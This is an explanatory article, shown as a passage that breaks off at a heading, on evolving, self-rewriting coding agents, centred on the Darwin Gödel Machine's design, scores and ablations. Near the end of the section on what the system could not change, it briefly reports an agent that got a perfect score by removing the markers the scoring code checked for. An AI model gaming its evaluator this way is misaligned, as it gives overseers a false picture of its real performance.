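# Evolving software agents that rewrite their own architecture and run without a set end

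## Evolution as a procedure for changing programs

A software agent is a program that acts on a task or an environment by itself, often by calling a language model and tools such as a file editor. Programmers usually write and improve agents by hand. In an evolutionary approach, a system copies an agent, changes the copy, tests it, and makes further copies, mostly from the agents that did well. In many systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model writes the changes, and in some of these the agent revises its own program. Some of these processes run for a fixed number of rounds, while others have no set end. Researchers in artificial life have long asked whether a process with no set end keeps producing anything new.

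### What evolution requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another. These differences make some survive and reproduce at higher rates than others. The advantage is inherited, so parents with many descendants tend to have offspring with many descendants. The population changes as long as all three conditions hold.

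These conditions don't require genes. Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would also work, since only the correlation between parent and offspring matters. Scarcity isn't required either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection can also act on molecules. In experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues that Lewontin described, an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube and occasionally made mistakes. One mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a chemical that slowed the original to 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only in one environment, and the same is true of a program that does well on one set of tests.

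Programs easily meet the conditions for evolution. Copying a file gives almost perfect inheritance, and editing the copy gives variation. Few programs copy themselves (those in Tierra and Avida, two artificial worlds of self-replicating code, are exceptions), so another program usually has to create differences in reproduction by running tests and deciding which programs to copy. This makes the procedure more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild, though Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to breeding. Alan Turing drew the parallel with programs in 1950. In a passage reproduced in *Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012), the structure of a machine stands for hereditary material, changes to it stand for mutations, and the experimenter's judgment stands for natural selection.

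Philosophers still debate whether Lewontin's conditions are exactly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples, including populations that meet the conditions but stay at a stable equilibrium. For software, the condition most likely to fail is inheritance of the advantage. An agent may pass a test by luck, which its copies do not inherit, so choosing parents by that result does not improve the next generation.

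### One generation by hand

Genetic programming is the branch of computing that evolves executable programs. In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, Koza and Poli work through an example small enough to check by hand, finding a program whose output equals x² + x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1. The run starts with four random programs. Each program's error is the area between its curve and the target curve. The program x + 1, for instance, differs from the target by x², so its error is the area under x² from −1 to 1, which is two thirds.

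| Program | Gap to the target | Error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | x² | 0.67 | Passes on an exact copy; also recombines with x² + 1 |
| x² + 1 | x | 1.00 | Recombines with x + 1 |
| 2 | x² + x − 1 | 1.70 | Passes on a mutated copy |
| x | x² + 1 | 2.67 | Leaves no offspring |

(The tutorial prints 1.67 for the constant program, but the integral comes to 1.70.)

A weighted random draw picks the parents. Better programs are more likely to be chosen, but the draw can pass over the best program and can pick a poor one, as it does here with the constant 2. The mutation replaces the 2 with a randomly generated expression, x divided by x, which always equals 1. By chance, this lowers the error from 1.70 to 1.00.

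Recombination swaps randomly chosen pieces of two parents. The piece x + 1 from the first parent replaces one x in the second parent, x · x + 1. This gives (x + 1) · x + 1, which expands to the target, x² + x + 1. The replaced x goes to the first parent, which becomes the program x, identical to the worst member of the old population. Average error across the four programs drops from 1.51 to 1.08, and the run stops because one program's error is below the preset limit of 0.01.

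Koza and Poli call the example contrived. Real runs follow the same steps, but they use thousands or millions of programs and rarely find a perfect answer after one generation.

### The parts of an evolving agent system

An agent built on a language model consists of the model's weights and the agent's architecture. The weights are the billions of numbers learned during training. The architecture is all of the agent's own code apart from the weights, including its tools, prompts, memory and the order in which it does its work. Variation is any step that makes a changed copy of an agent, whether by random mutation, recombination or a deliberate edit. The original agent is the parent, the changed copy is the child, and an agent's lineage is its chain of ancestors.

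The evaluator is the set of tests and scoring code used to judge an agent, and the score is the result, which biologists would call fitness. Selection is the rule or process by which some agents leave more descendants than others. The outer loop is the code that chooses parents, runs the evaluator and decides what to keep. Many systems keep an archive of past agents, any of which may become a parent again. A changed agent is viable if it still runs and can still edit code. Careful experimenters set aside held-out tasks, which play no part in guiding changes or choosing parents, for an unbiased final measurement.

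Authors disagree on how much "architecture" covers. Koza and Poli used it to mean the number and type of a program's subroutines and how they call one another. In the 1990s, genetic programming already had operations for altering these during a run. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to the control code around the model, its workflow and the organisation of several agents into a team, and classes memory, skills, tools and context separately as "assets". The broader sense includes both groups and excludes only the model's weights.

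Zhou and colleagues also distinguish between an agent changing other programs and changing itself. Most of a coding agent's edits, such as repairing a bug in a customer's software, do not change the agent. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues do not count the search performed by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that breeds better algorithms, as self-evolution. They require that a change alter the agent itself and come from its experience. The agent must also keep the change and use it in later work, and that work must improve, which passing tests on the current patch does not show.

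An edit to the architecture changes text files, so a person can read it line by line and restore the old version. Changing the weights means retraining the model, which takes far more computation, and Zhou and colleagues note that deeper changes influence more decisions and become harder to attribute or reverse. The best-known recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), keeps its language models frozen to limit costs, as do most experiments with self-rewriting agents. Every gain in such an experiment comes from making better use of an unchanged model.

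### From evolving programs to evolving agents

Turing suggested in 1948 that machine intelligence might come from an "evolutionary search". McDermott and O'Reilly write that the first success was probably Lawrence Fogel's work in the 1960s. Fogel evolved finite state machines, simple devices that move between a fixed set of states. In the 1980s Cramer evolved tree-shaped programs, including one that multiplied numbers. John Koza's 1992 book then turned genetic programming into a field with standard methods and test problems. In all of this work, a user supplied the measure of success and a central loop ranked the whole population, so the programs did not control their own evolution.

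A group in Kraków removed the central ranking in its evolutionary multi-agent systems, which date from 1996. *Agent-Oriented Model of Simulated Evolution* (Kisiel-Dorohinicki, 2002) sets out the design. Each agent holds a quantity called life energy. When two agents meet, they compare the quality of their solutions, and the one with the worse solution gives the other a fixed amount of energy. High energy makes reproduction more likely and low energy makes death more likely, so selection happens through many local encounters and the population can grow or shrink by itself. The group's overview, AGH's *Augmenting evolution with agency*, contrasts this with the "god-like" selection of ordinary evolutionary algorithms. However, the agents in the 2002 example did not evolve their own code, since they inherited only a candidate answer to a numerical problem.

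In *Deliberate Evolution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Brazier, Jonker and colleagues (2000) raised a different objection, that evolution "just happens" to agents of this kind. They built a prototype in which an agent deliberately designs other agents. It starts from the properties a new agent should have, works out a structure that would produce them, and adds the agent to the running system. The designing agent needed hand-written formal knowledge linking structures to properties, for which language models now supply a rough substitute. *Evolution through Large Models*, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places between the early theory and the current systems, used a model trained on code to propose the mutations.

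Robol and Giorgini (2026), in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, went further and put the whole cycle inside one running agent. Their agent starts in a simulated delivery world with a text description, a few basic commands and no goals. When it meets information it cannot use, a language model writes new goals and code for it. The agent tries them out, keeps what works and discards the rest. It found workable goals from almost nothing, but it was poor at carrying successful behaviour forward and became less robust as the environment grew more complex. Copying a program's file preserves its inherited behaviour automatically, whereas having a model rewrite the code may not.

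### The Gödel machine, and why testing replaced proof

All of these systems accept a change because it appears to work. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a theoretical design for a single program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. This is not evolution in Lewontin's sense, because there is no population and no selection among rivals, but it gave later work the aim of a program that improves its own method of improvement.

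The machine's initial code contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, formal statements that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever is known about the environment, the initial code itself and the goal. In the standard case the goal is to maximise utility u, the expected sum of rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life. The searcher generates candidate replacement programs and looks for a proof that

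u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present code).

Once the proof searcher finds a proof that switching to a new program is better than keeping the present code, the new program takes over and may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. Keeping the present code includes continuing to search for something better, so the proof establishes that switching now is better than waiting for any later discovery. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem rests on this point. The theorem holds relative to the axioms and the initial searcher, and assumes that the axioms are consistent.

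Some limits come from logic. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore real improvements that it cannot prove, however much computing power it has. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber did not consider either result much of a problem, because a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life, and some improvements are easy to prove, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead. He added that humans cannot do much either when no proof exists.

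That last remark is hard to accept, because engineers constantly adopt unproved changes by trying them. For an agent built on a language model, the practical obstacle to a proof comes well before Gödel's theorem. Nobody can write the axioms, which would have to describe how the model responds to every new prompt and tool. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which may confuse a coding agent if it was tuned for a different setup, even though it sounds certain to help. Engineers can find out by running the agent with and without the tool.

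The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, replacing the proof with a score on coding tasks and losing the guarantee that the proof provided. A benchmark samples a limited set of tasks, and a change that raises the score today may lead to a dead end, which is one reason to keep an archive of older agents to return to. The design also assumes that an agent better at coding tasks is better at rewriting itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that in tests so far, systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement remains unproven.

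### Three lifetimes

"Unbounded lifetime" is a description, not an established technical term. It can refer to how long one agent keeps running, how long its code remains available as a parent, or how long the whole process continues.

In basic genetic programming, a program runs only long enough to get a score, its code is available for only one generation unless it is selected for copying, and the process ends when it meets a preset criterion. In the Kraków systems, an agent can reproduce only while it is running. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive, so its agents can still become parents after they finish their work and stop running. Every viable agent keeps some chance of selection until the process ends, which was after 80 iterations in the published experiments. The Gödel machine runs once, for a time that may be unknown in advance, and has no descendants.

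Researchers mostly use other terms, such as archives when old code stays available, and continuous or online evolution when agents change while they work. The related field of continual learning studies agents that learn over an indefinite stream of interaction. The most common term for the whole process is open-ended evolution, which *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes as the ongoing production of new adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity. It also says there is no full consensus on a definition, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) found no rigorous one in earlier work. Proposed definitions differ a good deal. For example, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) requires that the mechanism of change itself keep changing and that the system's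 capacity to adapt have no finite limit.

"Unbounded evolution", a formal term from Adams and colleagues that *PEPA* (2026) applies to a robot, means that a system's states or rules continue without repeating for longer than they could if the system were isolated from its environment. A program can run forever without meeting this definition. For example, a clock program that is never switched off still repeats itself every twelve hours.

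## How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites and tests itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a family tree of coding agents from a single ancestor. Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI released it in 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its code and logs are public, so outsiders can check how each agent was produced.

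The ancestor consists of a language model, a short prompt and two tools. One tool runs shell commands. The other displays and changes files, but only whole files, so the agent has to rewrite an entire file to fix a single line. Zhang and colleagues kept this first agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine separately on two benchmarks. The first, SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that a solution counts only if it passes all of a set of tests hidden from the model. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 hard exercises in six programming languages, according to Epoch AI's *Aider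 Polyglot*. Most involve writing one file from scratch, while a SWE-bench task may require changes in several files of a large project.

### Choosing a parent

Each iteration begins with a weighted random draw from the archive. An agent's weight is

weight = sigmoid(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is its score, as the share of tasks solved, and c is the number of its children that still work. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Agents with a perfect score leave the draw.

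Here is the rule applied to an archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score s | Working children c | Sigmoid value | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 24% |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 65% |

Agent B has the best score, but its four children cut its weight to a fifth, so C is far more likely to become the parent. If none of the three had children, B would be the most likely choice, at 61%. The rule favours good agents that the system has not yet explored much, but still gives A a real chance. Because c counts only working children, an agent whose children all break keeps its full weight, and the system may choose it repeatedly.

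The sigmoid flattens at high scores. Raising an agent's score from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies its weight by about 2.5, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 3%. This didn't matter in the published runs, where no agent scored near 0.8.

### From a failed task to a proposal

The outer loop then needs something for the parent to improve. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes how it chooses. On Polyglot it always draws a random task from those the parent failed. On SWE-bench, three goals written in advance get a chance first:

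- If at least 10% of the parent's tasks ended with an empty patch, meaning no change to the code at all, there is a 25% chance that the goal is to fix this.
- Otherwise there is a 25% chance that the goal is to deal with randomness in the agent's results.
- Otherwise, if the parent ran out of context (the amount of text its model can take in at once) on a failed task, there is a 25% chance that the goal is to fix that.

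If the loop picks none of these, it draws a failed task at random. A parent with both kinds of problem therefore starts from a failed task 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analysed the parent's test logs, although Zhang and colleagues' overview of the method describes the parent as doing this itself. They found o1 better at reasoning than the other models then available. For a failed task, o1 received the parent's source code, the log of its attempt and the patch it produced, along with the issue, the hidden tests and their results. It was told to choose one improvement that would help on any project and to write it up as an issue that a software engineer could implement.

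Since o1 sees the hidden tests, its proposals could in principle carry answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The parent receives only the written proposal, not the failure that prompted it. Later work by He found no detectable tendency for the edits to repair that failure more often than the parent's other failures.

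### Editing and testing the child

The parent now works on a copy of its own code as it would on any other project with an open issue. It reads the files, makes changes and may write tests for them, inside an isolated environment with a time limit. In both experiments, the parent uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024, for this step. The agents also use that model for SWE-bench tasks, but they use OpenAI's smaller o3-mini for Polyglot tasks.

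The evaluator tests each child in stages. On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it is viable, and if it is, it goes on to 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a child that solves more than 40% of the first 10 tasks goes on to 50 others. The stages are meant to save money, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 in model fees, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks.

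The system then adds every viable child to the archive, however low its score, and discards the rest. In the main SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children were viable. The next iteration draws its parents from the enlarged archive. The system worked on two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot.

### Scores after 80 iterations

The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the ancestor. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the ancestor and the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%, respectively.

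The ancestor scored about the same on both sets of Polyglot tasks, but the winner scored seven points lower on the full benchmark than on the tasks used to pick it. Some drop is normal, because the winner probably had some luck on those tasks. The full benchmark includes the tasks from the run, so the gain on held-out tasks alone was probably a little smaller than 16.5 points.

There was no similar retest on all of SWE-bench Verified. The 200 tasks come from only three projects: 153 from Django (a framework for building websites), 25 from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and 22 from Astropy (a library for astronomers). The whole benchmark has 500 tasks from twelve projects, with 231 from Django, according to a breakdown by the programmer Simon Willison. Still, the 200 tasks don't seem unusually easy. The best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced by April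 2025 was OpenHands, which also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It solved 51.0% of the 200 tasks and 53.0% of the full set.

The system began with a very basic agent and produced one that roughly matched the best open-source agent built by hand. On Polyglot, its best agent did much better than Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it against that benchmark for over a year.

### What the winning agents had changed

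Zhang and colleagues print the code changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent. There are six, in this order:

1. The agent checks its patch before finishing. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, it starts again, up to a limit of three attempts.
2. The file tool can show a chosen range of lines.
3. A command that replaces one piece of text with another takes the place of overwriting the whole file. It refuses to act unless the old text occurs exactly once.
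4. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent asks the model to summarise the older messages and continues from the summary and the two latest messages.
5. The agent produces up to three valid patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has another model call judge which is best.
6. Later attempts can draw on the earlier patches and their test results, and the judge comes in only if the best test scores are tied.

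These are sensible engineering changes, and a programmer could understand all of them. Before the first edit, the agent already had code for running existing tests and for choosing between tied solutions, but its main routine didn't use that code until the fifth change. That change also made the agent do more work on each task, so some of the higher score came from using more computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

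How an idea was implemented could matter as much as the idea itself. In the SWE-bench run, agents 6 and 24 both came from attempts to make file editing finer. Agent 6 kept the old overwrite command and added options for editing by line or by token (a small unit of code), with checks on the surrounding text. It scored 23.3%. Agent 24, which had the simple text replacement command from the list above, scored 40.5%, and many later agents descended from it. A system that tried each idea only once might have given up on finer editing after agent 6.

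Two agents in the winning lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues see this as a benefit of keeping weaker agents available. Scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, though, so the drops may partly reflect chance rather than worse agents.

The best Polyglot agent had similar changes. It could replace or insert text and undo its last edit. It made up to three attempts at each exercise, ran tests after each one, and used a summary of the results in the next attempt. A later change to the agent made that summary more detailed, with separate code for reading test output in Python, JavaScript and Rust.

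### Removing parts of the system

To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor: the ancestor edits every agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

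In a version where the same agent made every edit and never improved, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Repeated editing, with testing and selection, was therefore enough to produce most of the gain without agents becoming better at editing themselves.

The remaining 10 or 11 points are the evidence for self-improvement in the stronger sense. Some of those points probably came from self-editing agents breaking their children less often. On SWE-bench, only 32.5% of the fixed editor's children were viable. In He's count, the viable share fell from 42% in the first half of the fixed editor's run to 23% in the second, as the agents became less like the one editing them. With self-editing, it rose from 43% to 55%. More viable children provide more candidates to choose from, even if the average edit is no better.

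The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it also didn't select by score, and continued from the latest working agent even when that agent was worse than its parent. The greedy version is a fairer test of the archive because it selects by score but never goes back to a weaker agent. It finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot.

Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no repeat runs of the altered versions, and a gap of 8 points on 50 tasks is only four tasks. The failure of the version without an archive is too large to put down to chance, but the smaller differences would be more convincing with more runs.

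The versions also ran for the same number of iterations but on unequal budgets. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the fixed-editor and no-archive runs cost around $10,000 each. Part of the difference comes from the full version's success, since viable children go on to more tests and stronger agents cost more to test. Still, $22,000 would have paid for a longer fixed-editor run, or for two runs. Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-editor version's gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that a longer run would not have helped much, but they did not compare the versions at equal cost.

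### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

An agent that evolves with one language model on one set of tasks may pick up techniques that work only with that model or those tasks. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each run and changed either the language model or the benchmark, without evolving the agent further.

| Agent from the run on | Tested on | Model | Ancestor | Evolved agent |
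|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | as in the main runs | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | as in the main runs | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one it evolved with, it scored 40 points higher than the ancestor. On Polyglot, it nearly matched the agent evolved on that benchmark, although it had not been selected for its performance there.

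The Polyglot agent's gains with the two Claude models are only about three exercises out of 225, though Zhang and colleagues count these results too as evidence of general improvement. Its gain on SWE-bench was also small. Its changes may have mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, or suited short exercises in a single file. Switching the unimproved ancestor from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a larger gain than the whole evolutionary run achieved.

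The relative importance of model and architecture seems to vary. On Polyglot, the evolved architecture hardly mattered with a better model, but on SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor until it had the evolved tools.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version on Polyglot's Python exercises alone. Its best agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the run on all six languages. On the other languages, which its run had not included, it did somewhat worse than that agent but much better than both the ancestor and Aider.

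### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified was good for an open-source agent in early 2025, though Zhang and colleagues noted that closed commercial systems were already ahead. It is now far behind the best scores, which had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommends, according to van Weelie (2026) in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The top Polyglot result in LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot* is 88.0%, for OpenAI's GPT-5. That figure is not directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because the leaderboard allows a second attempt after the model has seen the test errors, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did not get.

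OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training and could reproduce details of the tasks or their human-written fixes. All four tasks that OpenAI gives as examples of this are among the 200 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's test set.

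OpenAI tested later models, so this doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had memorised those fixes. Memory alone could not explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the ancestor and its descendants used the same model. Memory could still have contributed if better tools helped the model apply a fix it remembered.

The comparison between architectures with the model held fixed is the more durable result. It is unclear whether evolution would add as much to a current model. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models can do well on existing coding benchmarks with simpler architectures, though they expect tools, memory and parallel work to remain useful on harder tasks. Their rule for choosing parents would need adjusting, since it gives an agent that solves 95% of its tasks only 4% more weight than one that solves 80%.

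### What the system could not change

Agents in these experiments could rewrite only their own architecture. The language model stayed frozen, and agents could not change the outer loop, which included the rule for selecting parents, the archive and the evaluator. In the public code, the outer loop is in a separate file from the agent. Zhang and colleagues explain that evolving the outer loop as well could have taken vastly more computation.

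The agent also had no control over the step in which o1 chose what to improve, so a descendant could get better at carrying out proposals but not at making them. According to the paper, there is no fundamental obstacle to giving the agent this job, but in these runs o1 did it.

A fixed evaluator also ties the process to one measure of success. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents the assumed link between coding scores and self-improvement as established. The higher share of viable children gives the link some support. However, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, so the best-scoring agent may not be the best parent. Putting the evaluator out of reach does not guarantee accurate scores either. In a separate experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the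 scoring code looked for. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could evolve the tasks together with the agents, so the process no longer depends on a single fixed objective.

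## Whether an agent's changes to itself are aimed or random

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases most of its edits on a task that the parent agent failed, which looks more purposeful than biological mutation, which happens regardless of what an organism needs. But a rising score doesn't show that the edits repaired the failures that prompted them. Edits that helped some tasks and hurt others more or less at random could also raise the score, as long as the system built new agents mainly from those that scored well. Looking only at successful edits doesn't show whether the changes were aimed. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the edits that a similar system kept matched each agent's main kinds of failure, but selection can produce such a match by discarding the edits that didn't fit.

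### Random mutation and edits by a language model

Ordinary genetic programming changes code at random. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared this with edits by a small language model trained on programmers' changes to code. They put up to five bugs, four wrong variable names and a wrong divisor, into a short program that computes whether the sum of four bits is odd or even. Each method had one step to produce a program that passed the tests. Random mutation's chance of success fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, because a partly repaired program still fails and random mutation rarely makes several correct changes at once. None of 100,000 mutations fixed all five bugs, while the language model could fix them in one edit.

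Random changes break programs less often than might be expected. Schulte, Fry and Fast (2012) randomly mutated 22 programs in *Software Mutational Robustness*, and over 30% of the mutations left a program that still passed its tests. Most mutations did break something, though, and a mutation that doesn't change the test results doesn't raise the score either.

A language model's edits are somewhat aimed even when it hasn't read about any failure, because it has learned what sensible code looks like. Whether reading about a particular failure directs the edit at that failure is a separate question.

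### A test with its origins in bacteria

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria become resistant to a virus in response to it or by chance beforehand. They grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors. If exposure caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and all the cultures would have similar counts. If mutations happened at random during growth, a culture with an early mutation would contain many resistant descendants, while most cultures would have few or none. The counts varied widely, which was evidence that the mutations happened before exposure.

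He applied the same idea to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose outer loop usually picks a failed task at random as the target for each edit. Suppose a parent failed 30 tasks and its child solves 3 of them. If the choice of target made no difference to the edit, the target would have a 3 in 30 chance of being among those three. Adding up these chances over all edits gives the number of repaired targets to expect if the edits were not aimed. Each comparison is within a single child, so it doesn't matter whether that child is a good agent or a poor one.

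The public logs contained 145 usable edits, where the edit targeted a specific task and the resulting child worked and attempted that task. The children solved 12 of their target tasks, compared with 16.4 expected by chance.

| Run | Edits | Targets repaired | Expected by chance (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full system | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, fixed editor | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench, no archive | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
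| Polyglot, full system | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, fixed editor | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Polyglot, no archive | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All runs | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

The children repaired 8.3% of their targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points, so the edits may have been aimed a little, but probably not much. By He's estimate, the test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of 10 points and a 72% chance of detecting one of 6.

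In an evolving population, later parents depend on earlier results, which can upset standard statistical tests. He's main test avoids the problem by treating the data as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each target's repair, at odds that are fair if the edits have no aim. Each edit multiplies the money by

1 + λ(y − q),

where y is 1 if the child solved its target and 0 if not, q is the share of the parent's failures that the child solved, and λ is the size of the stake. Without aim, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however the run unfolds. Averaged over 20 different stakes, the gambler finished with 0.15.

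The proposals were often generic. Early in the main SWE-bench run, three different failures from two projects all led o1 to propose letting the agent edit a range of lines, which fits its instruction to look for general improvements. An edit that helps equally with every failure is not aimed in He's sense, but it may be very useful.

He anticipated this objection and replied that even a general edit should repair the failure that prompted it more often than others if it removes that failure's cause, unless all the failures have the same cause. That is a fair reply, but o1 may have suggested much the same improvements whichever failure it read. Reading failures may still have been useful, even though the choice of failure made no detectable difference.

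The goals that Zhang and colleagues wrote in advance did not clearly do better. Among children that attempted 50 or more tasks, every working child with the goal of fixing empty patches left a smaller share of patches empty than its parent. But only 8 of 25 attempts at this goal produced such a child, as did 6 of 34 attempts at the goal of staying within the model's context limit. In He's analysis, neither goal had a statistically clear effect on its problem once the failed attempts were counted.

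### What selection can do without aim

In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Test noise was estimated to account for no more than 3.3 points of that spread, based on the run without an archive, which leaves a real spread of about √(7.2² − 3.3²) = 6.4 points. When one parent scored 10 points above another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average. Selection therefore had plenty of heritable differences to act on.

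To see how far selection alone could go, He simulated the run with edits whose average effect was zero. The simulation used the measured spread, noise and share of viable children, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents. Over 2,000 runs, the median best score was 0.51, against 0.50 in the real run. The same method gave 0.44 for the fixed editor, against a real score of 0.39, and 0.24 for the version without an archive, against 0.23.

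He calls this a sufficiency check. It shows only that selection among unaimed edits could have produced the observed rise. The simulation's settings came from the same runs it reproduces, so the close match is not an independent prediction. The middle 90% of simulated runs ended between 0.37 and 0.65, a range wide enough to fit many other explanations, including that edits help slightly on average.

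The run without an archive limits how much aiming the edits can have helped. It kept every working child regardless of score, so if edits had gained more than about half a point on average, its best score would probably have been higher. Six edits led to the best SWE-bench agent. At half a point each, they would account for 3 of the 30 points it gained, and the rest would have come from selecting edits that did unusually well.

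An average of zero is still a good result for the language model, because random mutations to a working program mostly do nothing or break it. Here, about half of the edits produced a working agent, and those agents were about as likely to improve as to get worse, often by several points. The language model supplied useful variation even if its edits were not aimed at the failures it was given.

### Self-editing and working children

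In the ablations on SWE-bench, 49% of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33% of the fixed editor's edits, according to He's count. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, at 75% and 23%.

When the fixed editor made the changes, the odds of a working child fell by about 60% for every 10-point rise in the parent's score. The odds showed no such decline when agents edited themselves. One plausible reason is that the ancestor edits whole files, which becomes riskier as an agent's code grows.

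He found no evidence that better agents made better edits in other respects. The effect of an edit did not grow with the parent's quality, and the average effect fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. The full system's lead over the fixed editor may therefore come mostly from producing more working children. That advantage is limited, because 43% of children already worked in the first half of the main SWE-bench run, and the share could rise only about 2.3 times even if every edit eventually worked.

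### When feedback does direct a repair

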